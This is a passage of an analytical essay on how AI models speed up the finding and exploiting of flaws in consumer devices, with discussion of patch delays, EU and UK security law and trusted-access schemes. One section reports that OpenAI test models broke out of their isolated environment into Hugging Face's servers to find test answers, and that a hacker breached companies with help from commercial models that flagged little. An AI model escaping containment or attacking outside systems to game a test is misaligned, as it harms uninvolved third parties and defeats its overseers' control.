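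Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes than defenders can. As Carlini and colleagues point out, if a tenth of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. A device maker that ships a bad fix may have to replace thousands of devices that no longer start.

Bug reports from outside researchers add to defenders' work. 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings* describes how Apple limited how many reports a researcher may submit, with a 30-day waiting period, after AI models greatly increased the number of reports. Researchers can ask for a higher limit. d'Antoine writes that Apple paused the whole programme, but Apple has confirmed only the limit and the waiting period. MacRumors attributes the difficulty to Apple's reliance on people to check the reports, though the company now also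 uses AI for some of the checking. If even Apple can't keep up, a small webcam company that receives 100 AI-written reports may well ignore them all, including the correct ones.

### From a fix to an updated device

A fix doesn't protect a device until the maker has adapted it to that model, tested it and sent it out, and the device or its owner has installed it. Two years after Amazon released its fix, Pardee's tablet still didn't have it.

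Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Mandiant put the average time from a fix to the first known exploitation at 32 days for flaws exploited in 2021 and 2022, and at five days for those exploited in 2023. These averages exclude flaws that nobody exploited, so they don't mean that every flaw is exploited within days of its fix. They also predate agents that can write exploits. Individual cases vary widely. According to TrendAI, Ivanti fixed a flaw in its equipment for connecting to company networks on 11 February 2025, and spies began exploiting it in mid-March.

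Attackers are also exploiting vulnerabilities more often, at least against organisations. According to a Verizon report cited by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 31% of breaches started with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Exploited vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in.

Faster exploitation matters most to people who update quickly. If a phone installs fixes after ten days, an attacker who needs 32 days to write an exploit is too late, but one who needs five days has five days to use it. If a tablet gets its fix after 20 months, its owner is exposed for about 19 months when the exploit takes a month to write, and for about 20 months when it takes an hour. For devices that get fixes late, the price of an exploit matters more than how quickly it can be written, because a low price makes attackers more likely to target them.

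Some devices will never get a fix. In May 2025, the FBI warned that criminals were taking over old routers whose makers no longer issued updates, and advised owners to replace them. Nobody has a good count of such devices in people's homes, partly because, as the FTC's survey suggests, owners often can't tell whether their devices still get updates.

### What European and British law require

Two laws are meant to change this by placing more of the cost on manufacturers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It came into force on 10 December 2024, but its obligations start in stages.

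Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must give a first warning within 24 hours, details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These rules also apply to products they sold before the law came into force.

The main obligations start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers may then sell a product only if it has no known exploitable vulnerabilities and comes with secure default settings. They must provide free security updates without delay, normally for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must also tell buyers the month and year support will end. Where it makes sense for the product, updates must install automatically by default, though owners can turn this off. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of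 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 requires less but took effect earlier. Since 29 April 2024, makers of connected consumer products have had to avoid easily guessed default passwords, publish a contact for people who find flaws, and state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates. The law doesn't specify how long that period must be, so a maker can comply by promising a very short one. It also exempts most Wi-Fi-only tablets, which would include one like Pardee's.

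The British rule on passwords addresses the weakness Mirai exploited, and may do more against botnets than any rule about sophisticated flaws. The European law is more relevant to cheap exploits because it requires makers to fix flaws without delay, and a maker that takes twenty months to deliver an available fix could hardly claim to have done that. But its main obligations won't apply to most devices sold before December 2027, including millions of old televisions and cameras.

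The European law will also raise costs, especially for small makers. If the company with 10,000 routers had to repeat its round of fixes every year for five years, at $2.17 per router each time, it would spend almost $11 per router. On a cheap product, that could take the whole profit. Some companies will presumably raise prices or leave the market, and others may sell from abroad and hope that nobody enforces the rules. Buyers would lose some cheap products, but those products were cheap partly because their owners bore the security risk.

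### When safeguards stop defenders

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals to measure what they could do. Hugging Face did not know who was attacking it until OpenAI came forward.

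Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required submitting large numbers of the attacker's real commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, the model that later found the bugs in Pardee's exploit. They ran it on their own machines, so they didn't have to send the attacker's data to another company.

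Willison concludes that safeguards meant to protect people may be making them less safe. The attacking models had few safeguards, while the defenders could not use the best tools. The case is good evidence that safeguards can delay a defender at a bad moment, but weaker evidence that they do more harm than good overall, because nobody can count the attacks that refusals prevented. Hugging Face also had the hardware and staff to run a large model itself, and a small company might not.

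Investigations can be expensive even with a willing model. *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, argues that an agent's failed attempts cost little but leave the defender with a great deal to examine. The agent took about 17,600 actions, most of which led nowhere. OpenAI spent three million hours of processor time investigating, which outside experts valued at between $4 million and $15 million. lucavauda compares a middle estimate of $7 million with the $20,000 that Anthropic spent on the search that found the OpenBSD flaw, a ratio of 350 to 1. Those amounts come from unrelated projects, so the ratio doesn't describe any real attack. The point is still plausible, and it applies differently to households, which will reset an infected camera or throw it away rather than investigate it.

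Refusals also failed to stop a determined attacker. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their rules. Uren concludes that a model can't separate legitimate security work from crime based on the request alone, because the two often involve exactly the same work and differ in who is asking and why.

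This is the main argument for trusted access, in which a provider checks a defender's identity before allowing use of a stronger or less restricted model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, giving it to selected organisations along with $100 million in usage credits. Early access to Mythos let Mozilla search for flaws before most attackers had a comparable model. By contrast, in TrendAI's account of the Berlin contest, none of the contestants the author asked reported using Mythos or belonging to such a programme. The author considers the restricted public version, Fable 5, not very useful for security research.

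Deciding whom to trust is hard. A large browser company is easy to verify, but it is difficult to verify a volunteer who maintains a small piece of router software, or an owner like Pardee. Criminals can also steal an approved customer's key, as they have already done with ordinary API keys. And since open-weight models catch up within months, trusted access mostly gives defenders a head start, which helps only if makers release fixes quickly.

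Providers also need to approve defenders before an emergency. Hugging Face could not have waited a week for a provider to check its documents while an agent moved through its servers. A reasonable arrangement would let companies and established volunteers register in advance, with limits on what they can do and records that the provider can review afterwards. This would still exclude some honest people, but fewer than a general refusal does.

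### Who gains

Rescorla, a security engineer who wrote his draft for policymakers in July 2026, thinks attackers have the advantage now and may keep it for some time, mainly because of speed. Attackers have tools similar to the defenders', so they will probably find many of the same flaws, and they can use them before defenders finish distributing a fix. He adds that the models have not found every flaw even in the software they have examined, and that much software remains unexamined. The models have presumably not examined most of the firmware in consumer devices.

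He doesn't count Mozilla's success as a counterexample, because Mozilla had access to Mythos before most others did. This is a fair point about the general case, but it also supports giving defenders early access.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency's view that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that established advice still applies, though AI leaves less room for error. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) similarly calls effective security controls the best line of defence as models find more flaws.

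Basic precautions can work well because they can add a step to an attack. As lucavauda notes, an attack made of several steps succeeds only if every step does, so the probabilities multiply. If an attack has three steps that each work half the time, it succeeds in 12.5% of attempts, and at $20 an attempt each success costs $160 on average. A fourth step that works one time in ten lowers the success rate to 1.25% and raises the cost per success to $1,600. A household could add such a step by putting its smart devices on a separate network, which is free if the router allows it.

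The calculation assumes that the steps are independent. An agent often learns something in one attempt that helps in the next, so the real benefit may be smaller. But an imperfect added step can still make a 50-cent device unprofitable to attack.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. Rescorla is mostly concerned with flaws that defenders haven't fixed yet, while the NCSC is describing past attacks, which largely used known weaknesses. The agency can also count only the attacks that people notice and report, and attacks through unknown flaws are harder to notice. On 1 December, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risks for all organisations. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the agency's forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use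 AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure.

Many people also have old technology at home, where the usual advice works less well. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) is written for organisations, which can employ someone to install updates and watch for intruders. A household can change passwords and replace old devices, but it can't install an update the maker never wrote. The agency's optimism therefore applies more to a well-run company, or a recent phone, than to an eight-year-old camera.

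Other people expect software to become safer in the long run. Holley, who wrote Mozilla's account of the 271 flaws, argues that a program contains a finite number of defects, so defenders with good AI tools can eventually remove them all. *The AIpocalypse* also expresses hope that code will improve once developers work through the initial flood of reports. Fixes do give defenders an advantage, because each one removes a flaw from every updated copy, and attackers then have to find new flaws.

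Rescorla accepts that this may happen eventually. Vlcek also agrees that the number of flaws is finite, but thinks the industry is nowhere near the end of them, because each better model finds flaws that earlier ones missed. Developers also keep adding code, some of it written by models. TrendAI warns that models write similar code for unrelated projects, which may share the same flaws. One exploit could then work on products from several companies, as exploits for shared graphics drivers do now.

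Defenders could also replace old code instead of repairing it. Many serious flaws occur because languages such as C let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of memory. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes, but rewriting a large program by hand has usually cost too much. Rescorla reports that developers used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust in less than two weeks. He is less sure that such rewrites make software safer, because people can't carefully review so much new code in so little time.

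If rewriting proves safe, it could do more for consumer devices than searching for individual flaws, because it would remove whole classes of flaws before the product is sold. A search before the sale can remove only the flaws that models can find at the time. A television that passes such a check in 2026 may still be in use in 2034, when anyone may be able to rent a model that finds flaws the check missed. Its owner would then depend on the maker still issuing updates.
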